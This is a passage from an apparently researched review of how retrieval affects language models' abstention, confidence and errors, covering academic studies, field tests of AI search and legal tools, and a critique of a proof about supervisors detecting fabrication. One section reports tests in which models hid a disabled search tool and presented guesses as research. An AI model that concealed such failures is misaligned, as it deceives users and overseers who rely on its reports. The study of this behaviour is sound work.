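People labelled 115 difficult examples by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. Joren and colleagues then used it to label three larger sets:

- FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, with web pages chosen by people. The passages were sufficient for 77% of the questions.
- Musique requires the model to combine two to four facts. The passages were sufficient for 45% of the 500 questions tested.
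- HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. A search supplied five passages for each of 500 questions, and they were sufficient for about 44%.

The models came out in 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so their results are historical. This table covers the 115 hand-labelled questions, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Wrong | No answer | Insufficient: right | Wrong | No answer |
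|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model abstained much more often when the passages were insufficient, but still not often enough. Claude's error rate rose from 3% to 37%, and about four in five of the answers it gave without sufficient passages were wrong, compared with two in five for GPT-4o. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

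Better search could not have fixed the errors in the left half of the table, because the passages already supported an answer. Some of these errors may come from the reference answer, which sometimes conflicted with the source.

On the three larger sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude answered 67% to 89% of questions correctly when the passages were sufficient and 33% to 61% when they were not. A model can still be right with insufficient passages because it has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, it may have learned the answer in training, or a passage can supply the one step it was missing.

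### The fall in abstention

Retrieval improves accuracy overall but makes models less likely to abstain when they should, which Joren and colleagues call a paradox. When models were given retrieved passages, the share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The paper does not say which set of questions these figures cover. Claude's 52% abstention rate probably covers only questions with insufficient passages, because Claude answered about half or more of the questions correctly on each of the larger sets and so could not have abstained on 52% overall. If the earlier 84.1% covers all questions, the two figures describe different groups of questions and cannot be compared directly.

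The results for Mistral-7B are easier to interpret, since they cover the same 500 questions in each set with and without passages:

| Questions | Passages | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |

With retrieval, abstention on Musique fell by 18 points, but right answers rose by 22 and errors fell by 4. On HotpotQA, abstention rose slightly. Retrieval clearly improved results on both, and less abstention is desirable when the passages contain the answer. The harm occurs on questions whose passages do not contain it, which these averages include but do not show separately.

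Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text makes a model more confident and therefore more likely to answer, but they did not measure whether confidence rose.

### Deciding when to answer

Abstaining whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient discards too many correct answers. On Musique, GPT-4o correctly answered 61% of the questions with insufficient passages, and those answers made up nearly half of all its correct answers.

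Joren and colleagues instead combined the label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct. This was too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the one with the higher probability. A smaller model, FLAMe, read the passages in chunks and labelled them sufficient if any chunk was. A logistic regression then combined the confidence and the label into one score, and the system abstained when the score was below a chosen threshold. The system could therefore answer at 70% confidence when the passages were sufficient but abstain at the same confidence when they were not.

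The combined score usually gave a larger share of right answers than confidence alone at the same rate of answering. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, where it was right only 18% of the time and the regression gave the label no weight.

To train the model itself to abstain, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 Musique examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples whose passages were insufficient to answer the question. The trained model abstained on 2% of test questions, down from 12% before training, and its error rate rose from 59% to 75%.

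### Pages that name only the category

An insufficient passage may contain nothing useful, or it may almost answer the question. Rayeed and colleagues studied the second kind in November 2026. For example, a page may say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asks which specific form of hyperlipidemia it treats. The researchers named the resulting behaviour CLADE, for "category-level answering from deficient evidence".

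Their main test used 856 multiple-choice questions from PrimeKG, a database of drugs and diseases. Each question listed five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one. Among answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 84% to 95% were right when the page named the exact disease, compared with 45% to 59% when it named only the category.

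Those pages concern different facts, and the models also did worse on the category-only questions when they had no page at all. The researchers therefore took 130 questions whose page did name the disease and edited the page in two ways. One edit replaced the disease with its category, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned it. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B:

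| Page | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.2% |
| Category in place of the disease | 49.3% | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Sentence removed | 36.9% | 14.9% | 48.2% |

Keeping the sentence that stated the category reduced abstention by 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 23.6) compared with removing it, and increased errors by 5.1 points (0.5 to 10.3). Only the page differed, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between groups of questions.

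But right answers rose by about 12 points. The category name made the models answer more often, and 71% of the answers they gave were right with or without it. Some of the extra right answers may have come from ruling out options that did not fit the category. Including the category name is worthwhile if an error does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which many people would dispute for questions about drugs.

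The same edits to pages about which species eat, hunt, infest or pollinate one another cut abstention by 27.7 points. One unedited page in that set listed the genus *Antennaria* among the plants that American painted lady larvae eat but didn't name the species, and all five answer options were *Antennaria* species. OLMo and Granite abstained without the page but each picked a wrong species when given it.

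The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the problem. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact answer from a category-only page, but between 17.5% and 45% of the answers gave the category itself, such as "hyperlipidemia", which is vague but not false. The PrimeKG database also omits some real drug uses. For moxifloxacin, whose page mentioned only pneumonia, two models chose Legionnaires' disease, and the scoring counted this as an error even though the drug does treat it.

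Software can at least use a category name to search for the answer. Given the right category, a medical classification produced a list of typically 14 candidate diseases, which contained the answer 98.5% of the time. The right category was difficult to find because a drug's article usually mentions several. When Qwen2.5-7B chose the category, the whole process recovered a correct disease for 26.8% of the facts.

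### Missing and misleading passages

In August 2026, Setiawan tested whether three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, abstain when passages lack the answer and when they contain a false one. In the missing condition, all five passages ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. The misleading condition used four passages of that kind and a fifth in which Setiawan replaced the right answer with a wrong one. For a question about who sang a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer".

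Every prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the response form always offered "abstain" as a choice. One version added an explicit instruction to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. These are the shares of questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, that each model answered when it should have abstained:

| Model | Missing, no instruction | Missing, with instruction | Misleading, no instruction | Misleading, with instruction |
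|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 26.7% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |

Models given the instruction still answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, averaged over this set and HotpotQA, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

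It is debatable whether this counts as a failure to follow the instruction. The passage about Anne Archer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and the models had instructions to use nothing else. A reader with only such a passage often could not tell that it was false. The rates were lower on HotpotQA, at 14% to 28%, perhaps because a swapped name is more likely to clash with the other facts the question requires.

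Detecting a false passage requires some other source of information. Setiawan used the model's own memory: the system abstained if the answer from the passages conflicted with the one the model gave without them. This cut the rate on misleading questions to 13.3%, but the system then answered only 33% of questions with good passages, down from 79%. Memory worked poorly for this check because the models knew few of the answers. In a related check on Llama, comparing against the true answer instead of the remembered one almost eliminated the loss on good passages. A second independent search might work better than memory, but Setiawan did not test one.

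### What instructions and model choice change

Fasolino's results seem to contradict the idea that added text makes models readier to answer. Fasolino instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to answer from memory, it was right 83.7% of the time, so it had plenty of relevant knowledge.

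The runs covered only 37 distinct questions, and passages on a different topic are easier to dismiss than ones that nearly answer the question. Still, Setiawan found a consistent result when relevant-looking passages lacked the answer. The same model, with an instruction to abstain, answered fewer than 1% of questions. Rayeed and colleagues found that a page mentioning neither the disease nor its category raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page. Extra text therefore does not always discourage abstention, and what the text appears to contain matters more than whether it is present.

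Instructions mostly change how readily a model answers, more than they help it tell good evidence from bad. Fasolino's instruction prevented every error in the off-topic condition, but also every correct answer the model could have given from memory. Setiawan's instruction lowered the answer rate by 17 points on misleading passages and by 12 points on good ones, and nearly half of the answers lost on good passages had been correct. Rayeed and colleagues told models to abstain if a page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15 points on those pages, by 14 on pages that didn't mention the answer, and by 9 on pages that named the exact disease.

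The same instruction can also affect models very differently. Rayeed and colleagues' instruction raised OLMo's abstention on category-only pages from 18% to 56% but left Granite's almost unchanged, at 43% before and 42% after. Models also differ without any such instruction. On pages with no mention of the answer, Qwen2.5-7B abstained 84% of the time and OLMo 45%. A larger model was not necessarily better, since Qwen2.5-14B's answers from category-only pages were right about as often as Qwen2.5-7B's.

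The 2026 experiments all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's leading assistants. A developer would have to test its own model with its own instructions, and include passages that almost contain the answer.

### More errors or more confidence

Most of the results above are counts of right answers, errors and abstentions, which do not measure confidence. A model's error rate and its confidence are separate, and either can rise without the other. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found examples of both in medicine.

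They put 2,206 medical exam questions to nine models that are now old. Some prompts included an explanation supporting the right answer, and others included three irrelevant documents taken from unrelated questions. Confidence here is the probability the model gave to the option it chose, not a number it stated. The table shows the results with the documents placed before the question:

| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
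|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | None | 52% | 62% | 51% |
| Phi-3.5 | Three irrelevant | 52% | 90% | 80% |
| Phi-3.5 | Supporting | 86% | 98% | 84% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 38% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | Three irrelevant | 32% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | Supporting | 73% | 54% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 60% | 69% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Three irrelevant | 46% | 71% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Supporting | 90% | 83% | 61% |

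With irrelevant documents in the prompt, Phi-3.5 became far more confident, but its accuracy did not change. Its confidence in its wrong answers rose to between 80% and 84%, depending on where the documents were in the prompt. Llama 2 made more errors with no change in confidence, while Qwen2.5-72B made more errors and was more confident in them. The effect that Joren and colleagues guessed at therefore occurs in some models but not all.

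Phi and Qwen gained more confidence from supporting documents than from irrelevant ones, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the models can judge whether a document is relevant. But a model that judged relevance well would not have gained nearly 30 points of confidence from documents about other questions. The experiment also gave the models no option to abstain, and it used documents further off topic than a real search would usually return.

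All three models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones in every condition. The irrelevant documents made Phi-3.5 much more overconfident, but the gap in confidence between its right and wrong answers stayed at about 10 points.

Rayeed and colleagues found that confidence, again measured as the probability of the chosen option, was less informative on category-only pages. Its AUROC was 0.59 to 0.72 on those pages, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on pages that named the disease. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 98% confidence in its right answers from category-only pages and 99% in its wrong ones, though its AUROC of 0.59 means that a right answer still tended to have higher confidence than a wrong one. A filter that accepted only confident answers would have let most of the errors through.

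Setiawan's paper asserts that misleading passages make a model confident in its wrong answer. The models stated their confidence, but the paper's calibration figures combine answers with abstentions, so they do not show how confident the models were in the falsehoods they repeated.

### Missing clinical information

Tahermazandarani and colleagues studied how models answer when information may be incomplete, using 500 medical exam questions and no retrieval. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings. The strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and it remained slightly underconfident. According to the abstract, accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the results section describes accuracy as stable for all five models.

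The warnings removed nothing from the questions, so it is unsurprising that accuracy stayed stable. If a model detected that all the details were still there, lower confidence would not have been warranted.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". As described earlier, LLaMA-3 reported near-certainty in this test. This is strong evidence that its stated confidence was too high, and the retrieval studies mostly lack evidence of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how models handle missing clinical information, because the description of the patient was complete and only the correct option was missing. A model might reasonably have picked the nearest remaining diagnosis. Deleting a decisive test result from the case but keeping all the options would come closer to the situation a doctor faces.

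## Search engines and legal research tools tested on real questions

The experiments above gave small open models passages that a researcher had chosen. Commercial products choose their own documents, often from the live web, and an outside tester sees only the question, the answer and the cited sources. Field tests of such products in 2024 and 2025 found high error rates, but developers' own tests show that browsing makes errors much less common. These results can both be correct because the field tests used hard or unusual questions and products that developers have since replaced. Errors that remain after a search often come with a citation.

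### Eight AI search tools and 1,600 news excerpts

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight chatbots that search the web and reported the results in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every chatbot an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the right answer was always easy to find.

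They then checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and URL. Overall, the chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited a URL that led to an error page, sometimes even when Grok 3 had named the right article.

The researchers judged confidence by looking for hedges such as "it appears" and "might", and for admissions such as "I couldn't locate the exact article". ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its errors (89%) therefore came without a warning.

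CJR does not report how many of the 15 doubtful responses were errors, so these counts don't show whether ChatGPT sounded surer when it was wrong. If all 15 were errors, and the 66 responses not counted as errors were right, the AUROC of its hedging would be 0.56, the same as Sadi and colleagues found. If none of the 15 were errors, it would be 0.39, meaning ChatGPT hedged clearly more often when it was right.

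Whether a chatbot declined to answer also had little to do with whether it could access the article. Publishers can ask a chatbot's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it, not to visit their sites, and the researchers expected chatbots to decline questions about publishers that had done so. But Copilot declined more questions than it answered, even though none of the 20 publishers had blocked its crawler. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler, perhaps because it found copies elsewhere or ignored the request.

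### Why the paid versions were wrong more often

Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined fewer questions. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it also declined fewer questions and gave more right and more wrong answers.

CJR says premium chatbots gave "more confidently incorrect answers", meaning a larger number of definite answers that were wrong. The researchers did not compare how sure a typical error sounded in the paid and free versions.

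The test has other limits. The researchers acknowledge that few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt. They ran each query only once, although a chatbot can answer the same query differently each time. They also couldn't see which pages a chatbot had retrieved, so they couldn't tell whether an error came from a failed search or from the model misreading a page.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

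Legal research tools were a better test of retrieval because their makers advertised it as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its product "does not make up facts". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select those that produced the worst answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

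They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but had no citation. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
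| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, a collection of statistics on the marketing site EliteContentMarketer. All three legal products did better. But Practical Law, which searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, had a low hallucination rate mostly because it often gave no answer. When it answered, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw. A single false statement made an answer count as a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law.

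The study measured errors, not confidence. It could not have compared the tone of the legal tools with GPT-4's, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They also made the questions hard on purpose and warn against treating the results as the error rate in everyday legal work. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, so the figures are now out of date.

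### A real case by a judge who never existed

One example shows how a poor search result can lead to a confident error. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The search should have found nothing useful, but it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the case's embedding was similar to the question's. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the word "judge" appeared nine times in a text of about 900 words.

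The model then treated a document that resembled the question as one that answered it. It wrote that *Luther v. Locke* was one of Judge Wilgarten's notable opinions, and gave the citation, the court and the date, 11 January 2010. Judge Brinkema had written the opinion. It was unpublished, and only one later case outside the same dispute had cited it. Because the citation was genuine, a lawyer who checked only that the case existed might have missed the error.

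The researchers could often infer what had gone wrong by comparing answers with the lists of retrieved documents. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis and 20% of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Better search would not have prevented one Westlaw error, in which the model had a passage describing what the company Linden had announced about its users' intellectual property but presented the announcement as the court's view.

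Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its software removed citations to cases marked as no longer good law but left in the sentences that relied on them. If so, a safeguard against bad citations also removed the evidence a lawyer needed to catch the error.

### Does web access raise confidence in wrong answers?

In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Question writers start with a short answer and write a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. Each model also states its confidence. Later papers cite BrowseComp as finding that browsing raised calibration error and suggesting that web access may make a model more confident in its wrong answers.

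In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 questions of the same kind for the Chinese web and reported the same trend. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59 points without search to 65 with it. Its accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%, perhaps because it answered from unreliable pages instead of its own better knowledge. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so it was at most 73% with search. Without search it was about 82%, if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. DeepSeek-R1's confidence therefore probably fell when it searched, but its accuracy fell more.

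The study's other results don't show a general rise either. Calibration error averaged 49 points for the nine search products and 67 for the 15 models without search. OpenAI's DeepResearch, which searches repeatedly before it answers, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9 points). The two groups contain different systems, so their averages can't isolate the effect of search. Under the grading instructions, a missing confidence rating also counts as 100%, which would inflate the error of any system that left it out.

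*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because it tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the same questions in three settings. The model answered from memory, then with instructions to use a search tool, then after training to use the tool. The paper measured confidence in errors only on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so average confidence could not change just because search had solved the easier questions.

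| Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Memory only | 15.5% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | Told to search | 34.3% | 90% |
| Natural Questions | Trained to search | 43.1% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Memory only | 18.7% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | Told to search | 22.4% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | Trained to search | 27.4% | 97% |

Here the model made fewer errors but became more confident in those it still made. Some of this rise in confidence may come from the training, which rewarded right answers without penalising misplaced confidence. Training can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also rose when the model searched without extra training. By contrast, the model's confidence in wrong answers to a set of maths problems fell from 97% to 89% after it learned to use a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference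 to the tools' output, because running code gives definite feedback while retrieved text is noisy and ambiguous.

They then trained search agents with a variant of the RLCR reward that always scores a right answer above a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. This cut calibration error by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy, so search does not have to make a model overconfident.

The table gives no confidence for right answers, so it can't show an inversion. *BrowseConf* (2025) compared confidence in right and wrong answers for agents working on BrowseComp and found no inversion. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right about 30% of the time overall. It was badly overconfident when it stated 90–94% confidence, since only 53% of those answers were right. But answers with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average. Users of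 such an agent therefore have good reason to discount its stated confidence but still prefer its more confident answers.

### Error rates with browsing on and off

The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from developers who test the same model with and without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which a model writes long factual answers, such as biographies, and a second model with web access checks each claim. OpenAI published the error rates as charts. EliteContentMarketer transcribes the browsing-off rates, and its browsing-on figures for the biographies match OpenAI's chart.

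| Model | What OpenAI counted | Browsing on | Browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | False claims in biographies | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| o3 | False claims in biographies | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | False claims in biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | False claims in replies to typical ChatGPT requests | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Replies to those requests with a major error | 5.8% | 10.9% |

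Browsing cut the rate of false claims by roughly three-quarters or more in every comparison. Newer models also make fewer errors without browsing. For example, GPT-5 without web access did better on biographies than o3 did with it.

*UNIBROWSE* (2026), an independent study of questions that combine text and images, also found that browsing improved scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 38.6% when it answered directly and 63.2% when it could browse.

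OpenAI's figures depend on its automated grader, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader had usually caught an error the human checkers missed. But the grader also relies on the web, so if a false statement is widespread online, the assistant could repeat it and the grader could approve it.

These rates also can't be compared directly with those for the legal tools. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were false in each of five fields, including law and regulation. Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, asked deliberately hard questions and treated an unsupported citation as a hallucination even if the claim was true. Counting answers instead of claims is enough to raise the rate considerably. If 1% of claims are false and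 each answer contains eight independent claims, about 8% of answers contain an error.

Search tools sometimes fail, and an assistant that hides the failure presents a guess as research. OpenAI tested for this by disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. Its graders judged 61% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's and 9% of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that search was unavailable.

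Error rates have continued to fall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult requests, including medical, legal and financial ones. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported errors. OpenAI chose these requests because models often fail on them, so the results measure progress between models but don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

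### Newer tests of news and research assistants

News remains difficult. The ratings company NewsGuard checks whether leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news, and EliteContentMarketer collects its results:

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Debunked it | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 65% | 0% |

As with the paid search tools, the chatbots stopped declining to answer and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Answering more often doesn't account for all of the increase in errors, because the share of responses repeating the falsehood rose from 26% to 35% even among those that took a position, although the questions that chatbots used to decline may have been harder. In January 2026, 95 of 330 responses (29%) repeated a falsehood, but NewsGuard had changed the claims and added a chatbot, so the drop from 35%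 may not reflect better products.

A search tool helps only if the chatbot uses it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test *Wired* ran after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some major chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture, even though it was widely reported.

Even good agents usually fail on questions written to defeat search. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 423 questions in 13 languages, with clues scattered across pages, videos, maps and scanned documents. The best system answered 31.7% correctly. For 57.7% of the questions, none of the five models using their own built-in search answered correctly. These results show the limit of what agents can find and don't indicate how often they err on ordinary questions.

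By September 2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,041 court decisions about filings with material hallucinated by AI, according to EliteContentMarketer. These decisions show that lawyers and litigants still file false citations without catching them. But the count can rise even if the tools improve, because more people use AI or because courts notice more errors.

### Rarer errors that are harder to catch

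The GPT-5.2 figures may help explain why. Browsing cut the share of claims that were false by about three quarters, but cut the share of replies with a major error by only about half. The remaining false claims were therefore probably spread more thinly among true ones. A reader who checks two or three claims in a reply with an error will usually find them correct.

Citations can add to this impression without supporting the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Large shares of the statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. Agents that researched a question at length were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but they also made many unsupported statements. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper, argues that the typical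 failure of research agents is shifting from wrong answers to wrong citations, and proposes linking each key claim to the specific evidence for it.

Whether search still leaves a reader better off depends on how many errors the reader catches. If a share e of replies contain an error and the reader notices a share c of those, the reader is misled by e(1 − c) of all replies. With browsing off, 10.9% of GPT-5.2's replies had a major error, so a reader who caught half of them would be misled by about 5.5% of replies. With browsing on, a reader who caught none would be misled by 5.8%. Browsing would therefore harm the first reader only if it made them miss almost every error. The margin is wider for o3's biographies, where even a reader who caught no false claims with browsing would be worse off only if they would have caught more than three-quarters without it.

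The studies of trust above found that people tend to accept confident answers, but none of the tests in this section measured whether a citation changes how often readers catch an error. The legal tools suggest how much work a proper check takes. To catch the Wilgarten error, a lawyer had to open *Luther v. Locke* and look at who wrote it.

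## The proof that a reader of text alone cannot detect fabrication

Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible fabrication, however closely they read it. They support this with two theorems. The mathematics is short and mostly sound, but it rests on assumptions that real models often don't meet.

### One question in two possible worlds

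The proof's example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Dr. Yamamoto exists and published the study, so the honest response is to state its conclusion. In world B, there is no such researcher, so the honest response is to abstain.

Mason and Anand describe a model as a policy, a rule that gives each response r to a question q a probability π(r | q). The policy is the same in both worlds because the model sees only the question. They call it epistemically honest, with a margin of error ε, if it meets two conditions:

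- If the question has an answer, the policy gives the correct response with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
- If the question has no answer, the policy abstains with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

To be honest in both worlds, the policy would have to report the study's conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and abstain with probability at least 1 − ε on the same question. These probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. With a margin of 10%, for example, the model would have to report the conclusion at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time. No such policy exists, which proves the first theorem.

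This theorem limits what the model can do with the information it receives, and it has no term for a reader. If the model could search a complete database of publications, it could respond correctly in both worlds, even if its users still saw only text. Mason and Anand accept this when they define a second kind of policy that also receives documents. But the proof does not support their remark on the first theorem, where they state that the impossibility still holds with retrieval as long as the system outputs only text.

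### A real model learns in one world

The theorem keeps the policy fixed while the world changes, but a real model learns its policy from text that people wrote in one world. That text could include the study, papers that cite it and Dr. Yamamoto's web page in world A, but none of them in world B. Training would then produce two different models, and each would have to respond correctly only in its own world.

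The theorem therefore applies to questions for which the training text would have been the same whichever answer was true. For example, a question may concern a study that appeared after the developer collected the text, or one that the text never mentions. Such questions are much like those about unseen birthdays in the rare-facts theorem.

For many other questions, models can tell real subjects from invented ones using only the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of the questions, Qwen 2.5 on 9.1%, Mistral on 33.9% and Gemma 3 on 73.3%. The hallucination rate was 33.4% when the question asked what a concept meant and 16.2% when it asked whether the concept existed. Some of the low rates reflect general caution, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

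The definition of honesty is also unusually strict. Suppose the model has no record of the study and replies, "I cannot confirm that this study exists." The reply is true and warns the user in both worlds. But under the definition, a reply in world A is honest only if it gives the study's conclusion, so this one counts as dishonest. The model must therefore know the answer to be honest, whereas honesty in the ordinary sense requires only that it not pretend to know. If the definition accepted the qualified reply in both worlds, a single policy could satisfy it and the proof would fail.

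### A supervisor who cannot afford to check

In the second theorem, the model can retrieve documents, so it could behave differently in the two worlds. The theorem concerns whether training can teach it to do so. A supervisor rewards the model's responses but has limited resources for checking them. If checking a claim requires more than those resources, the supervisor sees only the question and the response.

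Suppose the model gives a plausible account of Dr. Yamamoto's findings that takes too much effort to check in either world. The supervisor sees the same thing in both worlds and so gives the same reward. Mason and Anand assume that training adjusts the model according to what the supervisor saw and the reward given, so the adjustments are the same on average in both worlds. They conclude that the model cannot learn to give this response in world A and abstain in world B.

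The assumption about adjustments leaves out the documents, but in common training methods such as PPO and GRPO, the adjustment depends on the model's entire input. Rewarding an answer when the study is in the input changes the model differently from rewarding the same answer when the input contains only an irrelevant page. Equal rewards still give the model no incentive to treat the two cases differently, so the theorem's basic point still holds for a question considered in isolation.

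But what a model learns from one question can affect how it answers others. A supervisor can check the claims that are easy to check, and from those the model may learn to answer when its documents support an answer and abstain when they don't. It can then apply the habit to claims that nobody checked. An experiment by Shi and colleagues provides some evidence of this transfer, since practice at declining impossible maths problems seemed to carry over to unanswerable factual questions.

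Rare checks can also be enough. Suppose the supervisor can check only one in every 100 responses of this kind. A response earns 1 point unless a check exposes it as a fabrication, in which case it loses 200, and abstaining earns 0. Fabricating then earns 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points on average, so the model does best to abstain in world B and answer in world A. The theorem excludes this arrangement by assuming that the supervisor can never check.

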